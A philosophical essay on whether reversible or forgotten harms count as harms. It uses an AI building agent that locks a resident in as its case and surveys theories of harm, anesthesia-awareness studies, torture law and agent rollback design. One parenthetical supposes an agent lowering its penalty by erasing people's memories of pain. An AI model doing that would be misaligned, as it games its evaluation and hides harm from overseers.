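A recent exchange might seem to let a defender of the sufficiency claim insist on comparing only 1:59 and 2:41. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg objected to Unruh's use of the temporal account with the case of a pill that raises Cesar's well-being from 0 to 10 for a while and then leaves it at 1 permanently. Since 1 is lower than 10, the account implies that Cesar suffers a harm when the boost fades, even though the pill did him only good. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, accepts that the drop is a harm but denies that the pill causes it, because the pill's good effect wears off. She adds that, when deciding whether to take the pill, Cesar should compare how he will end up with how he was before taking it.

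So the right earlier moment can vary with the context, but that is no reason to ignore later moments. For the resident, 1:59 is a good baseline, and at 2:10 she is worse off than she was then.

In Feinberg's own detention case, someone wrongfully detains a model, who therefore misses a beauty contest in which she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought that she was no worse off than before the detention, so the temporal account would wrongly imply that she wasn't harmed. Perry replies that she lost the option of entering the contest, and that this setback to her autonomy did make her worse off than before. He adds that the detention is a harm in itself. On this reasoning, the resident in (b) suffers a harm even if she doesn't mind staying in. The sleeper in (d) also loses an option, though not one she had any use for. Perry doesn't count every setback as a harm, so his view leaves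 open whether she is harmed.

### The trouble with version (a)

The temporal account does worst where the harm seems most obvious. In (a), the resident was already in pain at 1:59, before the agent did anything. She is at −4 both then and at 2:10, so by that comparison she is no worse off. Philosophers discuss the same problem using cases of delayed recovery, in which a patient is about to get better and a doctor gives her a drug that keeps her ill longer.

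There are several replies, and they don't all work equally well for the locked door:

- Unruh would compare the resident with how she was before the pain began. Say it began at 1:30. She then spends 70 minutes at 5 below her earlier level, a harm of 350. The lock makes the harm more severe by extending it, and the 40 minutes after 2:00 account for 200 of the total. To attribute that 200 to the agent, though, we need to ask what caused the pain to continue. Unruh treats this as a separate question, because she distinguishes suffering a harm from doing harm.
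- Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that people's prospects are part of how well off they are. When the lock closes, the resident's chance of quick relief disappears, so she is worse off at once. Rabenberg objects that we value a good chance of a benefit for the sake of the benefit, so losing the chance is not itself a loss of well-being.
- Perry tentatively suggests that someone who interferes with the body's natural tendency to heal makes a person worse off. This would cover many illnesses, but the resident needs medicine from the lobby. Perry's earlier point about lost options fits her better.

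Rabenberg draws a more radical conclusion, that getting worse is only one way to be harmed. He imagines Bob, who has a cold and will recover today unless someone warms the room by a few degrees. Warming the room harms Bob, although his cold gets no worse. In a second case, Bob is healthy and has taken a pill that will turn him into a bodybuilder, but warming the room stops the pill from working. Rabenberg thinks this doesn't harm Bob's health, even though Bob misses a larger improvement, because he isn't left in poor health as he was in the first case. Rabenberg therefore holds that preventing someone from improving in some respect also harms her if it leaves her badly off in that respect.

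This is probably the most convincing reply for (a), because it explains what is wrong with keeping someone in pain without relying on when the pain began. It also fits an ordinary judgment about cases Unruh mentions. Stopping an ambulance on its way to a person in pain seems to harm that person, but stopping the delivery of his Christmas present does not.

### Bad states and lost goods

Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman defend non-comparative accounts, on which you suffer harm if you are in a bad state, whatever the alternative. One attraction of these accounts is that they cover a person born with a painful condition, who has never been better off and so does not suffer harm on the temporal account.

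If a bad state means one below zero, the resident suffers harm in (a) and (c), at −4 and −2, but not in (b), where she is at 0, which is neutral. By this standard, an agent could keep a whole city idle indoors for an afternoon without harming anyone, as long as nobody found it unpleasant. Critics of the account raise similar cases about people who lose something but are still well off. In one, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. Unruh thinks it clear that a harm has occurred, even though the professor is still very intelligent.

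In Shiffrin's own version, as Perry quotes it, harm primarily involves imposing conditions from which a person is "reasonably alienated" or which conflict strongly with what she would rationally will. Pain counts because it compels the person's attention. A locked door can count too, since the resident in (b) wants to leave and cannot. Whether 40 minutes indoors conflicts strongly enough with her will is a matter of judgment, but unlike the simple threshold, this version does not exclude (b) just because her welfare is at zero.

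The appeal to the will also has problems. Rabenberg points out that a parent who makes a child stop playing in the mud goes against the child's will without harming her. He also asks how the account applies to an unconscious victim. Frances Kamm suggested to him that a person's will might include what she would object to if she could. On that reading, the sleeper in (d) may suffer a harm after all, because she would presumably object to being locked in.

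Rabenberg's case of the unconscious victim is close to a perfect undo. Someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then returns it to its original state, and you never feel anything. Rabenberg thinks the first act harms you and the second benefits you. His view assumes that a healthy body is good for you even when you can't feel it, which someone who thinks that only experiences matter would reject. If the assumption is right, the break was still a harm, even though it caused no pain and was completely repaired.

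Matthew Hanser's event-based account explains this naturally. As Rabenberg describes it, to suffer harm is to undergo an event, not to be in a state. The event is either losing a basic good, such as sight or intelligence, or being kept from gaining one. (Hanser extends the list to more complicated chains of prevention.) A loss happens at a particular time. Getting the good back is a separate event, and the loss still happened. If freedom to leave home is a basic good, the resident loses it at 2:00 in all four versions, including (d), and regains it at 2:40.

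Thomson proposed another way to handle pre-emption. In her view, someone harms you by causing you to be in one state while, by the same means, keeping you out of another that would have been better for you in some way. In (b), the agent keeps the resident from being in the park, so it harms her even if the timer would have done the same. Thomson's account, like Hanser's, has trouble with benefits. Rabenberg imagines asking a friend for a pill that will turn him into a Chicago Cubs baseball player, when another pill would have made him a St. Louis Cardinals player, which would have been even better. The pill only makes him better off, but because it prevents a greater improvement, both accounts imply that he suffers a harm.

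Unruh's hybrid account combines two of the earlier ideas. You suffer harm if and only if you have what she calls "ill-being" (welfare below zero) or your "well-being" (welfare above zero) is lower than it was before. The first condition covers (a) and (c), regardless of when the pain in (a) began. The second covers (b), where the resident's welfare falls from +1 to 0. Neither condition holds in (d).

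The hybrid account's verdict on (b) changes, though, if the resident was already sitting at home with nothing to do at 1:59, at 0, and was about to go out. During the next 40 minutes she is neither below zero nor worse off than before, so the account implies that she suffers no harm. Unruh accepts this result in similar cases. If Ann stops Bob from buying what would have been a winning lottery ticket, Bob misses a benefit but suffers no harm. Unruh thinks Ann's behavior may still be objectionable, because preventing a benefit is worse than failing to provide one. On the counterfactual account the resident still loses 40, and Perry would still say that she lost an option. So there is still something to hold against the agent in this case, but philosophers disagree about whether to call it a harm.

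### Harm at a time and harm to a life

Philosophers also disagree about how much of a person's life to consider. Feinberg imagined a taxi driver who negligently causes an accident on the way to the airport. The passenger breaks his leg and misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. Feinberg thought the driver harmed the passenger for the period before the crash, because during that time the passenger would have been better off uninjured. Perry asks why the comparison should stop there. If we count everything that would have happened without the accident, the accident made the passenger better off from the start, because it saved his life.

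The answer for the taxi passenger therefore depends on whether we ask about that afternoon or about his whole life. In a similar example from Rabenberg, an illness keeps him in bed for several painful months, but he learns lessons from it that make his life better overall. If we define harm only by how an event affects a person's whole life, catching the illness did not harm him, and he thinks that is plainly false.

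Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, sees no contradiction in calling the same event harmful over one period and beneficial over another. He discusses Hanser's example of the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who loses the use of his legs in an accident and receives bionic legs that are better than his original ones. The accident harms him in the short run and benefits him in the long run. Northcott compares it to an economic policy that raises output this year and lowers it next year. Whether we call the policy harmful depends on which year we care about.

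For the locked door, though, the loss remains whether we measure the resident's welfare over a short period or her whole life. Nothing later in her life makes up for the 40 minutes, so her lifetime total in (a) is 200 lower than it would have been. In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) considers a version of the counterfactual account that compares only what happens from the event onward. This version also counts the loss, because the event is the locking at 2:00. We would find no loss only if we started counting after 2:40, and none of these accounts gives us a reason to do that.

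Looking at a whole life does help the weak form of the sufficiency claim. At +1 a minute, an 80-year life is worth about 42 million, so a loss of 200 is roughly one part in 210,000. It is reasonable to say that 40 minutes of pain does not make someone's life go noticeably worse. Someone who thinks the value of a life is more than the sum of its minutes might even say the pain makes no difference to that value. But this defends the agent because the harm was small, so it would apply equally to a loss of the same size that nobody could undo.

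### Doing without the notion of harm

The many definitions of harm, and the many counterexamples to them, may mean that the notion itself is at fault. Bradley proposed in 2012 that philosophers let harm "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. He set out several requirements for an account of harm, including that it fit clear cases and explain why harm matters, and argued that the existing accounts fail. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern mention the suggestion that "more well-behaved notions" should replace harm, but they respond by trying to define harm for autonomous systems.

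Carlson's darts example shows why someone might want to replace the counterfactual account. You can throw at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and missing everything wins nothing. You are good enough to hit either board but not to hit the ring on purpose. Suppose that if you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and that if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed. On the counterfactual account, hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, yet you have no reason at all to prefer board 2. Comparing the prizes alone, without considering harm or benefit, clearly favors board 1.

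Rabenberg replies that even if moral theory could do without the concept of harm, it wouldn't follow that harm doesn't exist. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Alastair Norcross, who argues that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative is salient in the conversation.

Even if Bradley is right, the resident in (a) still spends 40 minutes at −4 that she could have spent at +1. Whether or not we call this a harm, it is hard to see why those minutes wouldn't give the agent a reason to leave the door unlocked. When the agent decides at 2:00, the pain it will prolong is still to come. Knowing that the door will open at 2:40 lets the agent predict how long the pain will last, but doesn't make the 40 minutes any less bad for her.

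If we gave up the notion of harm, we would lose the distinction between harming and failing to benefit. In (b), locking the resident in and not telling her about the sunshine might then both count as a loss of 40 minutes, and we would need another reason to object more strongly to locking her in. Her rights could provide that reason, since the agent isn't entitled to confine her, and they would also help us assess (d).

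The table shows what each account implies about the 40 minutes, and the last row shows what remains if we drop the notion of harm.

| Account | (a) Pain | (b) Lost time | (c) Fear | (d) Asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | Harm: 200 | Harm: 40 | Harm: 120 | No harm |
| Temporal comparative, 1:59 against 2:41 | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Temporal comparative, minute by minute | Harm, compared with before the pain began | Harm | Harm | No harm |
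| Non-comparative, with a threshold at zero | Harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Non-comparative, based on the will (Shiffrin) | Harm | Probably harm | Harm | Harm only if the will includes what a sleeper would object to |
| Event-based (Hanser) | Harm, if relief from pain or freedom to leave is a basic good | Harm, if freedom to leave is a basic good | Harm, if calm or freedom to leave is a basic good | Harm, if freedom to leave is a basic good |
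| Revised counterfactual (Thomson) | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm only if freedom to leave is good for a sleeper |
| Hybrid (Unruh) | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| No notion of harm (Bradley) | Welfare lower by 200 | Welfare lower by 40 | Welfare lower by 120 | No difference in welfare |

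## Suffering that ends and is forgotten

In version (a), the resident's body recovers, but she still remembers the afternoon. A defender of the sufficiency claim could say that this memory is the only thing left to object to, since unlocking the door undid every other change. So suppose that the medicine she fetches at 2:40 also erases her memory of the past hour, so that her pain has no lasting effect.

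None of the main accounts of harm mentions memory. On the non-comparative account, for instance, being in a bad state is enough for a person to have been harmed. But many people feel that pain matters less if nobody will remember it, and doctors sometimes act as if they agree.

### Parfit's operation

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a patient who needs an operation that is safe and always works but is extremely painful. He has to cooperate with the surgeon, so he can't have an anesthetic. Afterwards, a drug removes his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up in hospital and doesn't know whether the operation has happened yet. The nurse knows the facts about two patients, but not which of them he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today.

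Parfit would much rather be the first patient, and he expects most people to agree. If a minute of pain counts as a loss of 5, as it did for the resident, he is hoping for a loss of 3,000 rather than 300. He calls this attitude the bias towards the future.

The amnesia doesn't explain the preference. In a second version, the patient remembers that he suffered yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has one more to come. Parfit would still prefer to have had the five hours. Our inability to change the past also isn't enough to explain the preference. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon can't change that either, but he doesn't view the torture as he would if it were already over.

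Suffering can be bad even if the person who went through it no longer minds it. Parfit imagines learning that he has just been through a month of agony, which a drug has made him forget. He would regret the wasted month and might worry that the memories would return, but the agony itself would leave him indifferent. Even so, he writes, "our equanimity does not show that our past suffering was not bad". Relief that an ordeal is over only makes sense if the ordeal was bad. And if a patient had to choose beforehand, as the building agent does, he would surely choose one hour of painful surgery over ten, even though he would remember neither.

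Some writers hold that we needn't worry about future pain if memory won't connect it to the rest of our lives. They think a "double dose of amnesia", in which we have no memories during the pain and no memory of it afterwards, is as good as an anesthetic. Parfit finds this controversial and points out that his patient gets only a single dose, because he has all his memories during the operation, as does the resident. To show that later forgetting isn't enough, Parfit describes a man who knows he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. The man has reason to be concerned, though he will never remember the pain.

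We also view other people's past pain differently from our own. Later in the book, Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of terrible suffering. The next day he learns that she has already suffered for those months and died. Parfit thinks this would hardly comfort him. If that is right, the bias towards the future applies mostly to our own pain. The resident may be glad that her pain is behind her, but the people who decide whether the agent acted well are, like the exile, considering someone else's pain, and they have much less reason to discount it because it is past.

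Parfit also asks whether the bias is rational. He describes a man called Timeless, who is as gloomy on learning that he suffered for ten hours yesterday as he would be if the ten hours were still to come. Most of us think Timeless is making a mistake, but Parfit finds it hard to say what the mistake is without assuming that the bias is rational. Even if our relief is rational, the sufficiency claim also requires that the pain was no reason against causing it, and Parfit's cases don't support that.

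### Waking in surgery and forgetting it

Some patients go through something like Parfit's operation. In 2014 the philosopher Walter Glannon discussed a patient who wakes during surgery and feels pain. The anesthetist notices and gives him more pain relief and anesthetic, and the patient remembers nothing afterwards. Glannon thinks the pain harmed the patient, but only while he felt it.

Glannon adds that a drug that stops memories from forming might make the operation less bad while it is still going on. Much of what is bad about pain is how we react to it, including the dread of more, and a patient can't dread the next cut without remembering the last one, at least briefly. The resident wouldn't benefit in this way, because her medicine erases the memory only after the pain has stopped.

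In *The harm of intraoperative awareness* (2014), Levy disagrees with Glannon about which kind of consciousness matters. Glannon considers only phenomenal consciousness, which is how an experience feels, to be relevant, because only feelings can hurt. Levy suggests that access consciousness, which is awareness of information that a person can use or report, may matter more. His evidence includes pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain without being bothered by it. Glannon answers in *Intraoperative awareness* (2014) that pain can have a felt quality even if people don't mind it. Both views concern the patient's mind during the operation, so neither makes the harm depend on what she remembers the next day.

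Kolber (2014) argues in *The limited right to alter memory* that waking in surgery is a rare case where erasing a memory has a "limited downside", because many patients who remember it develop post-traumatic stress disorder. This is a good reason to prevent the memory, but in this argument the memory is a further harm, and it doesn't follow that the pain is harmless if the patient forgets it.

Kolber's main concern is that society sometimes needs a memory as evidence. He imagines a patient who wakes in surgery and overhears two surgeons planning to burn down the hospital. He had also discussed a real case, in *Freedom of Memory, Part 2* (2008), of a young mother who had a bone biopsy under local anesthetic. During the procedure she overheard that the tissue was cancerous and became distraught. The anesthetist quickly gave her a drug that stopped the memory from forming. She could not have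 complained about how she heard the news, because she didn't know she had heard it, but someone who has forgotten an injury may still have grounds for complaint.

The anesthetist Andrew Davidson pointed out that some people, such as infants and patients with dementia, can't form lasting memories (reported in Salis and Brenna, 2022, *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*). If forgotten pain didn't matter, the only reason to relieve these patients' pain would be to protect their bodies from the effects of stress, which few people would accept.

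Davidson's other example supports the opposite view. Under conscious sedation, doctors set broken bones and carry out other short procedures on patients who may wince or cry out but won't remember the procedure. The medical profession seems to accept some pain because the patient will forget it. Salis and Brenna give a practical reason for doing so, which is that opioids can cause nausea and slow the breathing, while common memory-blocking drugs tend to have a wider margin of safety. If forgetting pain were as good as not feeling it, doctors could often skip the opioids.

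Salis and Brenna defend conscious sedation by distinguishing two kinds of pain. "Phenomenal pain" is the immediate sensation, which painkillers treat. "Abstract pain" is everything else about a painful experience, such as the memory of it and the fear of needles that may follow, and memory-blocking drugs treat that. They suggest that doctors may be right to control the sensation only enough to prevent physical damage, and then give a second drug so that the patient doesn't remember it.

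Salis and Brenna's argument depends heavily on their definition of harm as a "lasting phenomenon" in which someone's well-being falls below what a rational person could find reasonably acceptable. The resident's forgotten 40 minutes might not qualify, depending on how long a harm must last. Salis and Brenna want a demanding definition because doctors have a duty to do no harm, and if every pain were a harm, this duty would count against nearly all of medicine. But they could avoid that problem without requiring harms to last, by treating the pain of an injection as a pro tanto harm that the injection's benefits outweigh.

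They also don't draw the conclusion that the sufficiency claim requires. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody gives patients memory-blocking drugs without any pain relief, "and rightly so", and that doctors must relieve severe pain where they can. Even when pain poses no physical danger, they call reducing it further "a purely ethical imperative". So they accept that there is a reason to prevent the pain, whether or not they would call it a harm.

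Vanessa Carbonell (2014), in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, argues that a patient who expects to forget a painful procedure has no less reason to fear it. She attributes the impression that the patient has less reason to three mistakes, about personal identity, what we anticipate, and how we use evidence from the past. As an example of the last mistake, a patient given a drug that causes amnesia may conclude that a fourth procedure won't hurt because she remembers nothing unpleasant about the first three. If the drug works, she would remember nothing unpleasant even if they had hurt.

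An engineer could make the same mistake about an agent. If the agent's actions erase the evidence of the pain they cause, a record that shows no pain is not a sign that the actions were harmless.

### What patients report during and after surgery

The usual way to find out whether patients were conscious under anesthesia is to ask them when they wake up. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anesthesia can teach us about consciousness, notes that this misses anything they have forgotten. The isolated forearm technique avoids this problem by checking for a response during anesthesia. Before giving a drug that paralyzes the muscles, the anesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm so that the drug doesn't reach the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

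*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) describes a study of 260 adults at six hospitals who were tested after receiving a breathing tube. Twelve (4.6%) squeezed a hand when asked, and five of them squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

A later study of younger patients, *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, found a higher rate. Of 338 patients, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), half of those who responded also indicated they were in pain. The study's lead researcher, Richard Lennertz, stressed that anesthesia is safe overall and that the patients had no memory of these experiences.

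The numbers are very different when researchers count only what patients remember. The UK's fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) collected reports of accidental awareness and found about one for every 19,600 anesthetics given nationally. The rate was about 1 in 8,200 when patients received a paralyzing drug and 1 in 136,000 when they did not.

So patients in the 2017 study responded about 900 times as often as patients in the audit reported being awake. That ratio may overstate how many patients forget an ordeal for each one who remembers. The audit depended on patients coming forward, and studies that question everyone find a higher rate, one or two in a thousand. Squeezing a hand on request may also involve much less than being fully awake. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* emphasizes that patients in forearm studies do not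 move spontaneously to alert anyone. A fully awake person in agony would presumably use their free hand to do so.

Some patients reported pain at the time, and none of those questioned later remembered it. This is the most important finding for the question of harm. We usually judge whether other people are in pain by what they tell us, and by that standard these patients were. They could also use and report information about their pain, so they seem to have had both kinds of consciousness that Glannon and Levy discuss. We can't tell from the studies how bad the pain was or how long it lasted.

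*5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* found that 75% of the experiences patients reported lasted less than five minutes, but 51% of the patients felt distress and 41% had longer-term adverse effects. A very short episode can therefore do lasting damage to someone who remembers it, which is a strong reason to prevent the memory. But the audit could not include patients who had forgotten, so it is not evidence that they were unharmed.

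Propofol, a common anesthetic, often stings as it enters the vein. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, only 102 of 1,043 patients remembered the pain the next day. Many patients had visibly reacted to the injection, but these reactions did not distinguish those who remembered the pain from those who did not. Such reactions don't prove that a patient felt pain, but if they are even a rough guide, later memory is a poor measure of whether the injection hurt.

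The other study, *Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes* (2021), gave 26 healthy volunteers a memory task with painful stimulation at intervals. Midazolam, a sedative that blocks memory, cut their score for recollection from 1.78 to 0.73. Yet connections between brain areas were mostly stronger with the drug than without it. The drug did not stop the brain from responding, although we can't tell from brain scans how much the volunteers minded the pain.

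Forgetting is also less dependable than doctors sometimes suggest. A patient writing for SBS, the Australian broadcaster, described waking during a gastroscopy, gagging and trying to scream while someone shouted to hold her arms. It was the third time she had woken under conscious sedation. She had received midazolam, which should have made her forget, but she remembered her terror.

### The case for judging by memory

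The most famous evidence that people remember pain differently from how they felt it comes from colonoscopies in the 1990s, when many patients had little sedation. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during the procedure, which lasted from four minutes to more than an hour. Afterwards, the patients judged how much pain they had felt in total. Their judgments closely followed the pain at its worst moment and in the last few minutes, and the length of the procedure made almost no difference.

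Suppose one patient rates their pain each minute as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, for a total of 28. A second patient has the same five minutes followed by three milder ones, rated 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 35. If memory roughly averages the worst moment and the last, the first patient will remember the procedure as an 8 and the second as a 4.5, even though the second went through all the same pain and then more.

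Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place briefly at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the whole experience slightly less unpleasant than the other patients did (4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9) and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years.

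These experiments show that we can't use memory to measure how much pain there was. The trial doesn't settle whether the extra minutes were good for the patients. Those minutes increased the total pain but improved the memory of it, and a person could reasonably accept that trade.

Kahneman took the memory of suffering seriously. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he contrasts the experiencing self, which lives through each moment, with the remembering self, which evaluates past experiences and makes decisions. He asks readers to imagine an operation during which they will scream and beg the surgeon to stop, followed by a drug that erases the memory. He informally observed that most people are remarkably indifferent to this prospect. He felt some pity for his own suffering self, but no more than he would feel for a stranger in pain.

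This is a real challenge to the view that forgotten pain matters as much as any other. People plan their lives around what they expect to remember, and it seems presumptuous to tell them they are wrong about their own good. But it offers the building agent only a limited defence, because the resident is a stranger to the agent and its designers, and most people think the pain an act would cause a stranger is a good reason not to do it.

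A philosophical version of the challenge draws on David Velleman's argument in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that we can't work out how good a life is by adding up its moments. A life that begins in misery and ends in success may be better than one that goes the other way, even if the totals are equal, because of how the events fit together as a story. The resident's forty forgotten minutes of pain teach her nothing and lead to nothing, so they have no place in her story and, on this view, may not make her life any worse.

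This is fairly convincing for a single short episode, but much less so when the episodes are long or frequent. Someone who spent an hour in agony every night for 50 years, and forgot it each morning, would suffer for more than 18,000 hours, the equivalent of over two years without a break. At the values used for the resident, the loss is about 5.5 million, or roughly an eighth of the total value of an 80-year life. Yet the story of her life would be the same as if she had slept through those hours.

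A defender could say that her story does change, because so many hours are missing from it. But dreamless sleep would leave the same gap. If she could choose each night between an hour of agony and an hour of dreamless sleep, with identical memories every morning, the two lives would differ only in the pain, and it is hard to believe she would have no reason to choose sleep.

Velleman can accept this because he holds that people have an interest in being well off at each moment and another in having a good life, and that the second doesn't reduce to the first. So a pain could leave her life as a whole no worse and still be bad for her that night. Someone who thinks that only the remembering self matters can't say the pain was bad for her that night, and has to treat the two lives as equally good.

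This also limits what the weak form of the sufficiency claim can take from the argument. A brief, mild pain during a sedated procedure probably does count for little, especially if the patient has agreed to it for the sake of her health. If forgetting were the reason it counted for little, then 18,000 hours of agony would count for little too. (It would also give an agent with access to people's memories an easy way to lower its penalty.)

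### The requirement of "prolonged mental harm"

The US federal torture statute, which Congress passed in 1994, defines torture as an act specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering on someone in the torturer's custody or control. For mental suffering, it also requires a lasting effect, "prolonged mental harm", which must result from one of four things: severe physical pain or the threat of it, mind-altering drugs or similar procedures, a threat of imminent death, or a threat to do any of these things to someone else.

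In August 2002, a Justice Department memo signed by Jay Bybee interpreted "prolonged" as lasting for months or even years. A second memo of the same date applied the condition to waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The memo accepted that this was a threat of imminent death, but concluded that it would not cause severe mental suffering in the legal sense, because the CIA did not expect prolonged mental harm and had advised that relief came almost immediately once the cloth was removed. It also denied that the technique caused severe physical pain.

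The department withdrew the general memo in 2004. In its replacement, Daniel Levin rejected any suggestion that the harm had to last for months or years, but still required it to have some lasting duration. In 2006 the UN Committee against Torture objected to any such requirement, telling the United States that psychological torture includes acts that cause severe mental suffering, however long it lasts. The international convention against torture mentions severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", and sets no minimum duration for either.

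The American condition has some merit as a rule of evidence. A criminal statute has to tell people clearly what it forbids, and a court can examine a lasting psychological injury more easily than a past state of mind. David Luban and Henry Shue reply in *Mental Torture* (2012) that this confuses what prosecutors need to prove with what mental torture is. They call the definition a "substitution trick" because it replaces the experience of suffering with a list of its causes and effects.

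Even this statute has no such condition for physical pain. An interrogator who deliberately inflicts severe physical pain on a prisoner for 40 minutes commits torture under the statute, even if the prisoner recovers completely and forgets it.

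## Lost time and missed chances

In version (b) of the locked-door case, the resident feels no pain or fear. She loses only 40 minutes, which she spends at home instead of in the park. The loss is small, but no undo command can restore any of that time.

### Whether any action is reversible

Anything an agent does to people takes up time they could have spent differently. Even if the agent later undoes every other effect, it can't give back that time. Taken strictly, this means that no action affecting people is fully reversible.

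The legal scholar Cass Sunstein grants in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that all losses are irreversible in one sense, "simply because time is linear". If someone plays tennis instead of working, that afternoon's work never happens. A couple who marry and then easily divorce will still have been married in between. Sunstein concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it. The same act could be described as "locking a door", which an agent can reverse, or as "keeping this resident in from 2:00 to 2:40 today", which it can't.

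The word also has several technical meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks whether each only describes a change or partly evaluates it. In the locked-door case, the lock's motor gave off a little heat that can't be recovered, so the locking was thermodynamically irreversible, though in a way that matters to no one. Medically, the resident in (a) recovers completely. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor can't recover its cost, as with money spent on advertising, and the resident similarly can't recover the 40 minutes. Someone who calls the locking "fully reversible" could be right in the medical sense and wrong in the economic one.

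The obvious reply is that the word "irreversible" is useless if it applies to everything. In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) require that a definition not make every change irreversible merely because time passes, or make every change reversible merely because someone with unlimited time and resources could undo it. They point out that every choice rules out others, and that children who go to school miss the games they would have played in those hours. If that made schooling irreversible, a warning about irreversible actions would apply to every action.

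I think this reply is right about the word. Asking for approval uses up someone's time, so an agent that needed approval for every action that did so would need approval even to ask. At half a minute each, the 1,904 requests from Waghmare and Sufi's approval gate would take a person about 16 hours to answer. Sunstein makes a similar point about environmental policy, where both sides of a decision often involve irreversible losses.

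But this reply doesn't successfully defend the sufficiency claim. It gives us a reason not to call a lost minute "irreversible", but not a reason to think that losing it did no harm. Pols and Romijn themselves say that reversible and irreversible harms are both harms.

### Where a threshold could go

Anyone who calls a harm "irreversible" needs a threshold, and most writers don't state one. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of these terms and found that 74.7% didn't define them. They found two senses in use. A change is categorically irreversible if it can't be reversed at all, as with extinction, and relatively irreversible if it can't be reversed on some timescale that people care about. Lost time is always irreversible in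 the categorical sense, but whether it is in the relative sense depends on the timescale. A delay that is negligible over a week may be far too long for someone waiting for an ambulance.

Pols and Romijn tie the threshold to whoever the change affects. A change is irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions:

- Its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer.
- The party lacks the means to undo them and can't acquire those means.
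- The change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as having no substitute, or creates something that has no equivalent.

A 99-year land lease may therefore be irreversible for a farmer in Tanzania but not for the country. By this definition, the resident's lost walk is probably not irreversible, since a walk tomorrow would do nearly as well. If she had been on her way to her sister's wedding, losing the same 40 minutes could have met all three conditions.

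This fits how people think about their time, most of which is interchangeable. But a building agent usually doesn't know whether the hour it takes from someone is one of these interchangeable hours. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if what people can do to make up for the loss is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. The agent is such an outsider. It can see that the park will be open tomorrow, but it can't tell whether going then would make up for missing today.

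Sunstein's earlier essay suggests a threshold based on size. A lost wisdom tooth is gone forever, but that is no reason to take special precautions to protect wisdom teeth. He calls irreversibility "a kind of amplifier" of harms that are already serious. This seems right, but it does little to support the sufficiency claim. If the size of a loss is what makes it matter, a large loss matters even when its cause is easy to reverse.

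Designers who set a size threshold must also decide what to add up before applying it. Suppose they ignore any delay shorter than a minute. An agent could then hold the resident at her door for 50 seconds, 50 times a day, and take almost 42 minutes from her without reaching the threshold. Adding up each person's delays over a day would catch this, but it would miss an agent that took 50 seconds from each of many people.

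### Why a rollback planner can ignore elapsed time

Some designers leave lost time out on purpose, and for one task they are right to. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what an agent should do when a user changes the instructions while it is still working. In one of their examples, the user switches from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue when the agent has already taken several steps. How much the agent can salvage depends on which of four classes its earlier actions belong to:

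| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the outside world | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file | The cost of that other action, "typically small" |
| Compensable | Nothing exactly undoes it, but a further step leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket | Always above zero, such as a cancellation fee |
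| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new instructions |

The total cost of adapting to the new instructions is

AdaptCost = C_comp + C_waste

where C_comp is the cost of the steps that undo or compensate for earlier actions, and C_waste is the cost of the agent's own work that it throws away. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and goes back to just before it. In tests with simulated tools, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that started again from scratch. The quality of the results was about the same.

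Neither term covers the time that has passed. Zhai and colleagues leave this time and the computation already used out of the agent's state because they consider both sunk costs that "play no role in rollback decisions".

Ignoring time already lost is reasonable when planning a rollback. In version (b), suppose the agent reconsiders at 2:20, when the resident has already lost 20 minutes. If it unlocks the door now, she loses 20 minutes in total, and if it waits until 2:40, she loses 40. Unlocking now is better by 20 minutes whether or not the planner counts the 20 already lost, so it will make the same choice either way.

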